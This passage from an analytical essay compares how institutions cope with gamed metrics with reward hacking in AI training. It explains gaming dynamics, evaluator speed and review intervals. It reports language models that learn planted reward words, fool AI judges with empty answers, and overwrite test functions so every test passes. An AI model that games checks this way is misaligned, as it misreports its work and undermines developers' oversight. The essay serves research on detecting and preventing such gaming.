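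Bank regulation also provides an example of an institution failing to cope. International rules require a bank to have enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, in proportion to its assets weighted by risk. *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* (Kane, 2013) describes how large banks persuaded rating agencies to overrate packages of loans, which made the assets look safer and the capital look sufficient. Most banks still reported far more capital than the minimum during the crisis, and the official ratios did not help predict which of them would need a rescue. Regulators failed to respond in time even though the gaming took years.

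So institutions can survive fast gaming, and they can fail even when gaming is slow. Slowness may still help, but something else must explain much of the difference.

### What else holds gaming back

Separate people have to learn an exploit separately, and this is the restraint on gaming that depends most directly on speed. The job-training centres, for example, had their own managers and considerable freedom. If one centre finds an exploit and the others take years to hear of it, the evaluator may catch the early cases before the exploit is common. Medicare's experience suggests that this protection is weak when all hospitals can read the same price list, because each can work out the exploit for itself.

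Exploits can also spread through people who sell them. US deposit insurance covers a depositor at any one bank only up to a limit. Kane describes a company called Promontory that split large deposits among its member banks, so that one customer could have as much as $50 million insured. Only one company had to come up with the idea, and more than 3,000 institutions had joined by 2013. Kane concludes that high volume gives an exploit something like squatter's rights, because authorities are reluctant to abolish something so many people use. If he is right, slow spread gives an evaluator time both to notice an exploit and to act before it has thousands of defenders. The evaluator would lose that chance if a gamer spread its exploits within days.

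Professional norms, by contrast, restrain people regardless of how fast they learn to game a metric. Kane compares regulation to bringing up a child. Parents start with rewards and punishments, but they hope the child will become ashamed to break the rules, so that little enforcement is needed. A teacher who thinks it disgraceful to alter a pupil's answers will not do so, however quickly she sees how it could be done and however long she teaches. Norms can wear away, though, when people watch colleagues cheat and prosper, so a fast-spreading exploit might weaken them indirectly (the section *Do evaluators keep up after a model is released?* covers whether cheating also spreads between AI agents).

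Kane doubts that shame will work on Wall Street. He thinks many bankers are like a clever child who obeys the words of a rule while defeating its purpose, and is proud of it. He calls this avoidance, as opposed to evasion, which breaks the rule outright. Parents can punish both, but a government mostly can't, because firms have a right to appeal and can help vote the government out.

Legal penalties can have only a limited effect on gaming, because much of it isn't cheating. In 1996–97 Chicago began to make pupils repeat a year if they failed a test, and to threaten staff at low-scoring schools. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) found that scores on the test rose sharply, while scores on a state test without these consequences showed no comparable rise. Cheating in classrooms also rose substantially, but it could explain only a very small part of the gains. Pupils had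 mostly become better at the particular skills tested and tried harder, especially on the last questions. Teachers also placed more children in special education, which kept many of their scores out of the results, and gave less attention to science and social studies.

Perhaps the threat of dismissal kept cheating rare in Chicago, or perhaps teachers had little need to cheat when legal methods worked so well. We can't tell which from Jacob's figures. Either way, a penalty needs an evaluator who can eventually identify and punish the offender, no matter how long the offender took to discover the offence. Medicare recovered its money by lowering rates for hospitals in general, which was a poor deterrent. A hospital that had changed nothing lost income along with the rest, and one that had found extra complications still earned more than it did.

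Random audits, like penalties, can deter gaming however quickly an exploit is found. If an exploit is worth $1,000 and an auditor examines one case in twenty, a fine of more than $20,000 makes the exploit unprofitable on average. The auditor must still recognise the exploit, though, and a new one may look like good work. Whistleblowers help with this because an insider can explain what the figures don't show. They shorten repair lag but don't lengthen discovery time. Whistleblowing also depends on someone knowing about the exploit and being willing to talk. Speed threatens it more than it threatens audits, because a warning that comes a month later is too late if the exploit does its damage in an afternoon.

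Then there is cost. Kane gives a condition for a rule that keeps firms out of a market:

cost of getting round the rule > extra profit from getting round it

Firms will obey as long as this inequality holds, and it has no term for time. Gowrisankaran and colleagues' results fit the idea that hospitals had left complications off their bills because thorough records take work. In the job-training programme, the other side of the inequality, the reward for gaming, was also small. Courty and Marschke describe the awards for good results as modest additions to a centre's budget, so a manager had limited reason to devote staff time to gaming.

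Cost and speed are separate in principle, but faster gaming tends to be cheaper too. Kane observed in the 1980s that computers and better communications had been making it cheaper for twenty years to get around financial rules. A program that tries ten thousand strategies overnight is faster than a team of accountants and much cheaper per strategy, so it may be worth using exploits that no accountant would have bothered with. If machines game more than people do, some of the difference that looks like an effect of speed could be an effect of cost.

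### Institutions that revise slowly on purpose

Part of the delay in repairing a metric is deliberate. By 2010 CMS was considering one adjustment to recover past overpayments and another to stop new ones, which together would have cut hospital rates by 6.8 per cent in one year. CMS feared this would disrupt many hospitals' finances. Even MedPAC, which wanted all the overpayments recovered with interest, recommended cuts of no more than 2 per cent a year for three years. HFMA (2022), from an association of healthcare finance managers, reports that the later recovery of $11 billion would have required a cut of 9.3 per cent if done at once, and that CMS planned four yearly steps of about 0.8 per cent instead. The repair had to allow for the budgets that hospitals had built around the wrong prices.

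Evaluators also wait in order to learn. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* argues that regulators would waste much effort if they wrote rules for every new technology as soon as it appeared, because some technologies fail. Early rules may also be badly framed, and so too strict or too lax.

Another reason is that people hold back if good results raise their next target. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, and Martin Weitzman gave it a simple mathematical form in 1980. Imagine a factory manager who earns a bonus *b* for every unit above a target. Each year the planner raises the target by a fraction λ of the amount by which the factory exceeded it. An extra unit this year earns *b* now, but it also makes the targets in later years harder to beat. If the manager discounts the future at a yearly interest rate *r*, the extra unit is worth

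b × r / (r + λ)

Managers have less reason to produce good results when the planner responds by raising the target more. With a bonus of $100 and an interest rate of 10 per cent, a planner who raises the target by a tenth of the excess leaves the manager with an incentive of $50, while one who raises it by half leaves about $17.

A planner cannot easily promise to ignore what it learns, a problem that Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole analysed in 1985. A firm that reveals how efficient it could be expects tougher terms next time, so it conceals some of its efficiency. A fixed review period is one way to make the planner's promise believable.

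Suppose a water company can spend $25 million once to reduce its costs by $10 million a year. If the regulator resets prices every year to match costs, the company keeps the saving for one year and loses $15 million, so it doesn't invest. If the regulator resets prices every five years, a company that invests at the start of the period keeps $50 million in savings and makes a profit of $25 million. After the next price review, customers get the benefit in lower prices. With two years left until the review, the company would recover only $20 million of the $25 million, so it would do better to wait until the review is over.

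Now suppose the company discovers that it can save $10 million a year by neglecting repairs that no quality measure detects. The five-year period lets it keep that saving too, so the delay rewards gaming as well as improvement. A regulator who shortened the period to stop the gaming would also discourage improvement. In practice, a long-term framework can allow adjustments along the way. Mahoney's *Evolution of the Regulatory Contract* discusses an account of early utility regulation in which companies and city governments made such adjustments frequently.

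The ratchet effect is an argument against taking people's gains away quickly, but less clearly against repairing measures quickly. A regulator who could see the neglected pipes could start counting them the next day without penalising honest savings. The difficulty arises when an evaluator sees that a number has improved but cannot tell why. The effect also requires somebody who looks ahead. A training algorithm that only increases today's reward does not hold back to avoid a stricter reward tomorrow, so the developer could change the reward every day without causing this effect. That might not be true of a model that understood its own training well enough to plan around it.

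Haste has another drawback, which applies to machines as much as to people. Courty and Marschke point out that evaluators must choose between prompt measures and accurate ones, and that short-term measures are especially easy to manipulate. The job-training centres could time the closing of a trainee's file to improve their results, but they could hardly have controlled the trainee's earnings over the next twenty years. An evaluator who relies on quicker measures to speed up may shorten both the repair lag and the discovery time.

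### How much does speed explain?

No study seems to isolate the effect of speed. Such a study would have to compare groups that had the same measure, stakes, penalties and professional habits, and differed only in how quickly they learned to game the measure. In the cases above, all of these factors vary at once. Hospitals learned quickly, but there was a limit to their exploit. Banks took longer, and the losses they could pass on to taxpayers had no obvious limit.

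On this evidence, the slowness of gaming probably explains less than half of institutions' success in containing it. Slowness matters most when an exploit has to pass from person to person and the evaluator is willing to act before it becomes popular, and little when the incentive is public or politics would delay a fix anyway. The small size of many exploits, the effort they take, and people's reluctance to do what they would be ashamed of seem to limit gaming more than slowness does, although nobody has measured how much any of these factors contributes.

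Premise 3 is therefore too strong as an account of how institutions have coped, but the conclusion about machines could still be true for other reasons. An optimizer that differed from people only in being faster might cause something like Medicare's trouble in 2008, which was expensive but manageable. One that also searched with little effort, felt no shame and had nothing to lose from a fine would lack several of the restraints that people face.

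## What does theory predict when the gamer adapts faster than the evaluator?

The formula L / (D + L) gives a first estimate of what happens when the gamer becomes faster, assuming that only the speeds of the gamer and evaluator change. With the earlier hypothetical figures, a D of 36 months and an L of 12, the measure is being gamed 25 per cent of the time. Suppose instead, again only as an illustration, that an optimizer needs 6 hours to find an exploit and the evaluator needs 72 to respond. The share is then 92 per cent, even though this evaluator is about 120 times faster than the first one. If the evaluator cuts its response time to one hour, the share falls to 14 per cent, which is below the original 25 even though the optimizer finds exploits thousands of times faster than the people did. By this formula, a faster gamer does not increase the share if the evaluator speeds up by the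 same factor.

### Exploits that run out

The formula assumes that there is always another exploit to find. Now suppose that a measure has only N exploits, that the gamer finds them one at a time, and that every repair is permanent. Each exploit does harm for a time L, so the total is

N × L

The total time a measure is gamed doesn't depend on D, the time it takes to discover each exploit. If a measure has ten exploits and each takes three days to repair, the measure is gamed for thirty days in total. When D is 36 months, those days are spread over thirty years. When D is six hours, they fall within five weeks, and after that nobody can game the measure. Faster discovery makes the harm happen sooner but doesn't add to it. Mozilla took advantage of this when it searched Firefox with Mythos.

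This result fails if the gamer has limited time to search. Speed then adds to the harm, because a slow optimizer runs out of time before it finds every exploit. In a training run of 1,000 hours with the same ten exploits and three-day repairs, an optimizer with a D of 6 hours finds all ten and games the measure for 720 hours. One with a D of 400 hours finds two and games it for 144 hours, and one with a D of more than 1,000 hours never games it.

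If the supply of exploits is endless, N × L grows without limit, and the share L / (D + L) is again the right quantity to use. Many real measures probably fall in between, with a few easy exploits and many obscure ones, so D grows as the evaluator removes the easy ones.

The calculation also treats every hour of gaming as equally harmful. If an exploit publishes patients' medical records, most of the harm happens in the first hour, so a quick repair afterwards prevents little of it. Only a long D helps, because it gives the evaluator time to find the flaw first.

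The gamer may also find many exploits at once, as Schneier fears with the tax code. If all ten appear on the first day and the evaluator can repair only one at a time, the measure still misleads for thirty days, but the last exploit to be repaired is in use the whole time. The exploits are open for a combined 165 days instead of 30, which matters if each does separate damage. The evidence on whether real repairs are permanent is covered in *Do developers repair faulty rewards in time, and do the repairs last?*

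### The slower player leads

Both calculations assume that an evaluator waits for an exploit and then repairs the measure. An evaluator could instead anticipate the gamer's response when choosing the measure. Economists call this a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves and a follower sees the move and responds. A leader who can predict the response picks the move that leads to the best outcome for the leader.

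*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies automated rules that sort people who may change their behaviour to get a better result. For example, when a bank scores loan applicants, they may sign up for many credit cards to raise their scores. Earlier research assumed that the bank moves first and applicants respond immediately. Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn gradually and found that the order of play depends on how often each side updates.

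In the model, the evaluator chooses a rule, θ, and the gamers together choose a behaviour, μ. The evaluator wants to reduce its loss E(μ, θ), the rule's average error on the data the gamers produce. The gamers want to reduce a different loss, G(μ, θ), which is lower when the rule treats them better. Neither side needs to know the other's loss.

An evaluator is *proactive* if it updates less often than the gamers and *reactive* if it updates more often. For example, if a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past the current version. If the company retrains the filter every couple of hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, beating the current version is nearly useless, so they have to write emails that will do well after the filter has reacted to them.

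Between two updates by the slower side, the faster side has time to find its best response. The slower side is therefore choosing among outcomes that already include that response:

- A slow evaluator looks for the θ that minimises E(μ\*(θ), θ), where μ\*(θ) is the gamers' best response to θ.
- Gamers who face a fast evaluator look for the μ that minimises G(μ, θ\*(μ)), where θ\*(μ) is the evaluator's best response to μ.

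Zrnic and colleagues prove that if the faster side makes enough updates in each round and both sides learn competently, play approaches the solution in which the slower side leads. The slower side leads because it moves rarely and is committed to each move, so the faster side has to adapt to it. A slow evaluator facing a fast optimizer is therefore the leader, and can do reasonably well if it anticipates the optimizer's response.

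We can calculate how well the evaluator does in an example from Zrnic and colleagues, where it predicts an outcome from a single score. Without gaming, the outcome equals the score plus some noise, so the right weight on the score is 1. The scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and the gamers can raise everyone's score by up to two units. The last column below shows the evaluator's loss, defined as half the average squared error, minus the unavoidable loss from noise. The last two rows follow from the formulas of Zrnic and colleagues, and the first two apply the same loss to simpler evaluators.

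| Evaluator | Weight on the score | How far gamers raise it | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, ignores gaming | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Ignores the score | 0 | No reason to | 0.50 |
| Slow, anticipates gaming | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Fast, faces gamers who anticipate its reaction | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

Anticipating the gaming removes four-fifths of the naive evaluator's loss, but most of the improvement comes from trusting the score less. The slow evaluator that plays perfectly does only a little better than one that ignores the score. The example is also artificial, because a rule that could subtract a constant from everybody's score would undo this kind of gaming completely.

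The fast evaluator does better still because the gamers hold back. If they raised the score by two units, the evaluator would soon cut its weight to 0.2, so they settle for one unit and a weight of 0.5, which leaves both sides better off. Zrnic and colleagues find the same pattern in logistic regression, another standard prediction method, where neither side ever does worse when the evaluator is faster. In a game of pure conflict, where one side's gain is the other's loss, moving second is also never worse than moving first. A guard who sees which door a thief chooses will do at least as well as one who must choose first. So their theorem gives no reason to be slow if one can be fast.

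But the fast evaluator's advantage depends on gamers looking ahead. Ride-hailing drivers do this when they log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to react to the apparent shortage, and return once fares have gone up. In the example, a training algorithm that only follows today's reward would always raise the score by two units. The fast evaluator would then end up with a weight of 0.2 and an extra loss of 0.40, the same as the slow evaluator that anticipates. So an evaluator facing a short-sighted optimizer could in principle use foresight instead of speed.

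### What the slow evaluator has to observe

The slow evaluator in the theorem doesn't start with any foresight. It learns by experiment:

1. Change the current rule slightly in a random direction and put the changed rule into use.
2. Wait until the gamers have adapted to it.
3. Observe the loss.
4. Adjust the rule, moving further away from a direction the higher the loss it produced.

Over many rounds the random parts cancel out and the rule gradually improves. This works if the loss, as a function of the rule, has a single valley, so that small improvements never get stuck at a rule that is only locally best.

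The third step is the hard one, because it requires the evaluator's true loss after the gamers have responded. A spam filter's owner can get a fair idea of this loss from users' spam reports. For job training, it meant measuring the effect on trainees' earnings, which took seven years at a few centres. In reinforcement learning, a developer who could easily compute the true value of every rollout would use it as the reward, and there would be little to game. But the procedure needs only the average loss for each version of the rule, so a developer could have experts examine a small sample of rollouts, which will work if the experts can recognise exploits.

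A second difficulty is the number of rounds needed. Zrnic and colleagues prove a guarantee in which the average excess loss shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rules tried, so halving it takes sixteen times as many rules. Real progress may be faster, but they ran their simulations for 50,000 rounds, including some for a rule with just one adjustable number. An evaluator that tried one rule a day would need 137 years to complete that many rounds, so an institution that revises its measures every eight or ten years could not learn this way.

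Here a fast gamer helps the evaluator, because the evaluator spends less time waiting for the response. If the gamer adapts in half an hour, as the model did in Prime Intellect's "copper" experiment, 50,000 rounds take just under three years. The evaluator still suffers from every bad rule it tries, so it would want to run these experiments where the gaming does no harm.

### Learning about gaming by trying the measure

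In *Dynamics of Performance Measurement Systems*, Marschke and Courty (2002) build a formal model on their point that designers learn about gaming only by trying a measure out. In the model, an organisation adjusts its incentives as it sees how people respond. The main prediction is that the correlation between the measure and the goal changes once the organisation starts to reward the measure.

An invented example shows how large the change can be. Three training centres raise their trainees' yearly earnings by $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000, and their scores are 11, 12 and 13. The correlation between scores and earnings gains is 1. The agency then starts paying for high scores, and the worst centre finds a trick that adds four points to its score. The scores are now 15, 12 and 13, and the correlation falls to about −0.65.

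The prediction can serve as a test for gaming that nobody can observe directly. Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, compare the association between a measure and the goal before and after an organisation introduces the measure. Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, restate the test as two criteria. If the correlation falls when a measure gets more weight in people's pay, the measure is distorted, meaning that it encourages the wrong mix of effort. The distortion could be innocent, with people working hard at useful tasks in the wrong proportions. If the covariance falls as well, and incentives as a whole have not become weaker, the distortion includes gaming. (Covariance is the degree to which two quantities vary together, before one divides by their spreads to get the correlation.)

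The evidence from the test is mixed. According to Sloof and van Praag, the job-training data gave only weak support. They themselves applied the test to US companies that began paying top managers according to Economic Value Added, a company's profit minus a charge for the capital it uses. Most of the companies had switched in the mid-1990s. They compared Economic Value Added with shareholders' returns before and after the switch.

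The correlation could have fallen without any gaming. A company may adopt a measure just when it happens to track the share price unusually well, and the correlation then returns to normal. Sloof and van Praag therefore matched the adopters with similar companies that had not switched, including one set chosen to deal with this problem. They concluded that managers did game the measure, but noted that it might still be better than the alternatives, since every practical measure has some distortion.

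The test is worst at detecting gaming that spreads quickly and evenly. If all three training centres in the example had added four points, the correlation would have stayed at 1 and the agency would have noticed nothing. Medicare's hospitals came close to this pattern when they recorded more complications for nearly every condition at once.

L cannot be shorter than the time it takes to observe the goal. An agency that learns about earnings after seven years can't run the test within one year. A developer whose experts can judge a model's work in an afternoon could run it daily, comparing the reward with the experts' verdicts before training and again as training proceeds.

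*Exploring Change in Organizational Rule Systems*, by Martínez-Moyano and Marschke, models the job-training history in a computer simulation in which both sides learn and pressure to change the rules builds as they do. Martínez-Moyano and Marschke consider it practically impossible for a new rule to end the cycle, because the rule would have to solve the known problems without creating new ones, and the centres would have to fail to notice it or respond.

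An evaluator's incentives can also delay a revision, however fast it learns. The states supervised the local centres, but the Department of Labor judged the states by the centres' results. When the department tightened the rule on closing files, many states asked it to remove the rule. An evaluator in the middle of such a hierarchy gains from the same inflated figures as the people it supervises, so it may prefer not to find the exploit.

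### Replacing a measure before anyone learns to game it

An evaluator that can't detect gaming quickly might still replace its measures. *Learning to Game the System* (Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos, 2020) works out when this is worthwhile. In the model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks. The employer's measure is more sensitive to one of them, but neither side knows which. If the worker neglects a task and nobody notices, he learns something about the measure that he can use again. The employer can pay to replace the measure, which makes that knowledge worthless.

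If the employer and the worker both care enough about the future of their relationship, the employer can promise bonuses that keep the worker honest and never needs to replace the performance measure. If they care very little, the relationship breaks down. In between, the best policy can be to replace the measure with a fixed probability at the end of every period, even though nobody has gamed it. The worker then has little reason to experiment, because whatever he learns may soon be useless.

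If the worker learns about the measure whether or not he neglects anything, random replacement can no longer discourage him from learning. When most learning happens this way, the best policy is to keep each measure for a fixed number of periods and then replace it, accepting some gaming towards the end. Li and colleagues think the job-training programme was closer to this second case. Another of their examples is General Electric, where peer reviews distinguished good managers from bad ones for the first few years, until employees learned to arrange good ratings for everyone.

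A training algorithm resembles both workers. It learns by trying things, including cutting corners, and repeats whatever earned a reward. But it doesn't decide whether learning an exploit will be worth the effort, so the threat of replacement has nothing to act on. What remains is the fixed schedule. If the evaluator replaces a measure after a time S, and an exploit becomes common after a shorter time D, the gamer exploits the measure for this share of the time:

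(S − D) / S

To keep the share at 25 per cent, the evaluator needs a new measure every four years when D is 36 months, and every eight hours when D is six hours. On the eight-hour schedule, the evaluator no longer has to notice the gaming, but it has to produce three good measures a day, each different enough that the old exploits fail. That seems feasible only if a machine can write the measures too.

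### Qualities that nobody measures

The theories discussed so far concern how quickly an evaluator corrects a measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider an evaluator who never corrects it. In their model, a person cares about several qualities of the world, but a robot improves only some of them because the person could not list them all. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point more of one quality means less of another.

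Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers may add up to at most 100. The designers can measure revenue and engagement, so these two make up the proxy. The table follows one possible path, with starting values chosen for simplicity and none of the four allowed to fall below zero.

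| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy works well, because revenue and engagement are low and easy to improve. After the total peaks, the proxy keeps rising while the total falls. The trade-off is worst in the last stretch, where the proxy gains 1 per cent and the total loses 12 per cent.

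Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every unmeasured quality ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the robot could reduce it a little more and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy measures, so the process would not have settled.

This outcome is harmful under two further conditions. First, trade-offs must worsen as they continue, so that no amount of revenue makes up for an unlimited loss of well-being. Second, at least one unmeasured quality must be able to fall far enough to matter. If it can fall without limit, optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's overall welfare below any given level.

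In this theorem, a slow optimizer reaches the same outcome as a fast one, only later. The outcome might change if the robot cared about more than its proxy. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for an agent that partly shares its evaluator's goals. If nine-tenths of the agent's motivation comes from the reward and one-tenth from those goals, every unmeasured quality gets a tenth of the weight it should. Measured qualities can get too much weight. For instance, a chatbot will write at excessive length if its scores rise with length but its users prefer brevity.

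### Updating the proxy in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person intervene at regular intervals. At each review, the person looks at the state of the world and keeps the proxy, replaces it, or switches the robot off. Without further assumptions, this achieves nothing, because the robot could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the first review. The only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

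They therefore assume that the robot is *efficient*, in the sense that it sacrifices an unmeasured quality only as far as the proxy needs. The person should then put into the proxy whichever qualities currently offer the most value for the resources they use. At the start of the example these are revenue and engagement, because a small increase in either uses a seventh of the resources that the same increase in diversity would. Near the current state, any rise in such a proxy is a real improvement. Further away, the ranking may change and the person has to choose again. The method works as long as

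speed of optimization × time between reviews < distance over which the proxy stays safe

Suppose that revenue and engagement each rise by one unit a day. They reach the best point after four days, and diversity and well-being hit zero after about six. A person who checks every day can stop the robot in time, but one who checks every week is too late. If the robot works ten times faster, it passes the best point in under ten hours and reaches the end in under fifteen, so a daily check is also too late. To be as safe as before, the person has to check ten times as often or slow the robot down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a 2026 paper, lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell among those who propose to limit optimization power.

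In the model, a late review can still work, because the person can name diversity and well-being as the new proxy and the robot will rebuild them. In reality, a community that has fallen apart may not recover, and the robot may have found ways to prevent a change of proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say their solution depends on a robot that does not obstruct the person's corrections.

It also depends on a person who can see, at every review, the current level of every quality and which ones now matter most. This is easier than writing them all into a reward, but the overseers in Christiano's story can no longer do it, so more frequent reviews would not help them.

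The model leaves out an important kind of gaming, in which the proxy rises without producing anything of value. Its proxies are incomplete, but they measure real revenue, which the designers do want. A training centre that picks a convenient date to close a file, or a language model that writes "copper" to earn a secret reward, raises a number that is worth nothing in itself. Raising such a proxy may bring no improvement even at the start, so the distance over which it stays safe can be zero.

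## How quickly does a training run find and spread an exploit?

In the historical cases, an exploit usually took a few months to a few years to become common. In the training experiments below, it took a few minutes to about a day if the model already occasionally produced the exploit. When the model almost never produced it, some runs ended before the exploit appeared. Premise 4, that machine optimizers find exploits much faster than people, therefore holds only under certain conditions.

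### How a rare exploit grows

Most of these experiments use a training algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). At each step the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares them with one another. It gives each attempt an *advantage*:

(reward of the attempt − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, the group changes nothing, because no attempt beat the average.

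Suppose a task is too hard for the model but the scorer has a flaw, so an exploit scores 1 and every other attempt scores 0. If one attempt in a group of 16 uses the exploit, its advantage is 3.9. If eight do, each has an advantage of 1, and if fifteen do, about 0.26. The algorithm reinforces each exploiting attempt most strongly when such attempts are rare, and stops reinforcing them once every attempt in the group uses the exploit.

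But first the model has to try the exploit. If each attempt contains it with probability p, a group of n attempts contains it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An exploit found in 0.16 per cent of attempts appears in about 2.5 per cent of groups of 16 attempts and about 9.7 per cent of groups of 64. Each rewarded appearance makes the next one slightly more likely, so an exploit can stay rare for a long time and then spread very quickly.

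Once an exploit is common, it can spread to nearly all of a model's answers with little more data. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on training with automatic checkers, describes a model that was already exploiting the checker in 56 per cent of its test answers when GRPO training began. After 320 more attempts, it did so in 98 per cent. By then the checker accepted nearly all the answers, but only 2 per cent were correct, down from 31 per cent.

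### Planted words

The "copper" run was one of six. In each run, Prime Intellect gave the same one-billion-parameter model the same forest prompt and secretly rewarded a different word. The third column below follows from the batch size of 128 stories.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Stories per step containing it, at the start | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
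| whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Among the more common words, doubling the starting frequency saved three to five steps. Prime Intellect says that the relationship flattens below 1 per cent, but in the table it appears to get steeper. "Tuesday" was half as frequent as "copper" and took at least 55 steps longer. When a word turns up only once in five steps, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce in most steps.

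The lowest frequencies are also very uncertain. All six are whole multiples of one in 640, so the company probably counted the words in 640 stories, in which case "Tuesday" appeared once and "copper" twice. The true rates could easily be several times higher or lower.

In the runs that the company tracked step by step, the planted word appeared in almost no attempts at first, then rose to about half of them over roughly 20 steps. Differences in hidden reward within a group peaked within two steps of that point, as expected, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. A developer who checked such a run every 50 steps could easily miss the entire rise.

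An exploit can be too rare to take hold in a training run of ordinary length. Prime Intellect concludes that training can amplify any exploit, however rare, and that rare ones just take longer. That may be true of a run that never ends, but one story in 640 is not especially rare. For *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with another AI model judging its answers. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Before training, the model produced any of 14 known tricks like these only 19 times in 174,760 answers, or about once every 36 steps at 256 answers a step. In three runs from a model without any added tricks, no exploit took hold within 300 steps.

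### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

In another set of runs, Prime Intellect's model wrote short texts under rules that a program could check, such as using no commas or exactly five sentences. The reward combined a visible score for following the rules with a hidden bonus for the word "silver". The company varied how the model could earn the visible score.

| What earned the visible score | How the score behaved | Steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
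|---|---|---|
| Keeping every rule at once | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Keeping the single easiest rule | At the maximum from the start | 47 |
| Keeping any one rule | At the maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

Hacking came soonest when the model could not improve its visible score, either because the task was too hard or because the model had already mastered it. This is because GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. Suppose an attempt earns 0.8 for completing the stated task and 0.2 for containing the hidden word, and one attempt in a group of 16 contains the word. If all 16 attempts succeed at the task, or all fail, their rewards differ only because of the word, and the attempt that contains it gets an advantage of 3.9. If half succeed, most of the variation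 in reward comes from the task. The attempt with the word then gets 1.4 if it also succeeds and −0.5 if it fails, or about 0.4 on average, so the word is reinforced about a ninth as strongly.

This can make an obvious fix fail. The company told the model not to use words containing "v", which ruled out "silver", and deducted points from the visible score for breaking the rule. The rule also excluded many ordinary words, so the visible score stopped rising early and the model used "silver" even more.

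Prime Intellect also reports that when the model was instructed not to write about metals, hacking occurred at step 41 instead of step 64. The company suggests that mentioning metals made the model more likely to write "silver". In a model three times the size, the same instruction moved hacking from step 66 to step 53. But permission to optimize for any scoring pattern sped up hacking in the smaller model and prevented it for at least 100 steps in the larger one. Because there is only one figure for each condition, some of these differences may be due to chance.

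The finding about easy tasks depends on how the exploit is rewarded. Using "silver" earned a bonus on top of the marks for good work, so a model that had mastered the task could still gain from it. In many coding and mathematics environments, a correct answer already earns the full reward and an exploit can add nothing, so easy tasks should protect against hacking.

Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that used the same judge and starting model. In each pair, one run trained on hard problems, which the model had solved once or twice in eight tries, and the other on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. An exploit took hold on the hard problems in seven pairs and on the easy problems in none. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of the answers to easy ones. A successful exploit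 on a hard problem therefore stood out more from the other answers in its group, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large.

Difficulty also matters for models that are not in training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzles with planted loopholes and made the puzzles harder in five stages. For most combinations of model and puzzle, each increase in difficulty led to more hacking.

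### Exploits that fail at first

A model may try an exploit often and still take some time to make it work. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems and let them overwrite the function that tested their programs, though nothing in the prompt suggested doing so. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed the tests, even if the model had written those tests itself.

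Training went through three phases:

1. For about the first ten steps, many attempts replaced the tests. But the models wrote real tests that their own programs failed, so the tampering rarely paid.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems. On medium and hard problems they seldom succeeded.
3. From about step 25, they went back to replacing the tests, this time with code that merely printed a message and could not fail. This soon dominated training.

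Wu and Tang saw the same pattern in both models with five random seeds. By the end of training, one model exploited the tests in 99.9 per cent of its attempts and the other in 78.9 per cent. When they could no longer tamper, they solved 1.2 and 1.9 per cent of new problems, compared with 15.2 and 6.8 per cent for models trained without the loophole.

Wu and Tang tested why the models returned to tampering by varying how much reward they got from honest solutions. When the problems were easier, the model that was better at programming kept solving them and never returned to the exploit, but the weaker model still did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could count in each update, and hacking took over sooner when the limit was lower. A scarcity of honest rewards therefore appears to be a cause of the hacking, not just a correlate.

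Wu and Tang also suggest that the honest phase improved the later hacking by teaching the models what passing output looks like. Their experiments don't test this, and the models might instead have happened to find tests that always pass.

### Predicting the onset

The largest collection of such runs is in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which covers 325 training runs and more than 19 million attempts at programming problems by models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. For each run, the paper records the onset, which is the step when hacks made up half of the attempts, or the last step if hacks never reached half.

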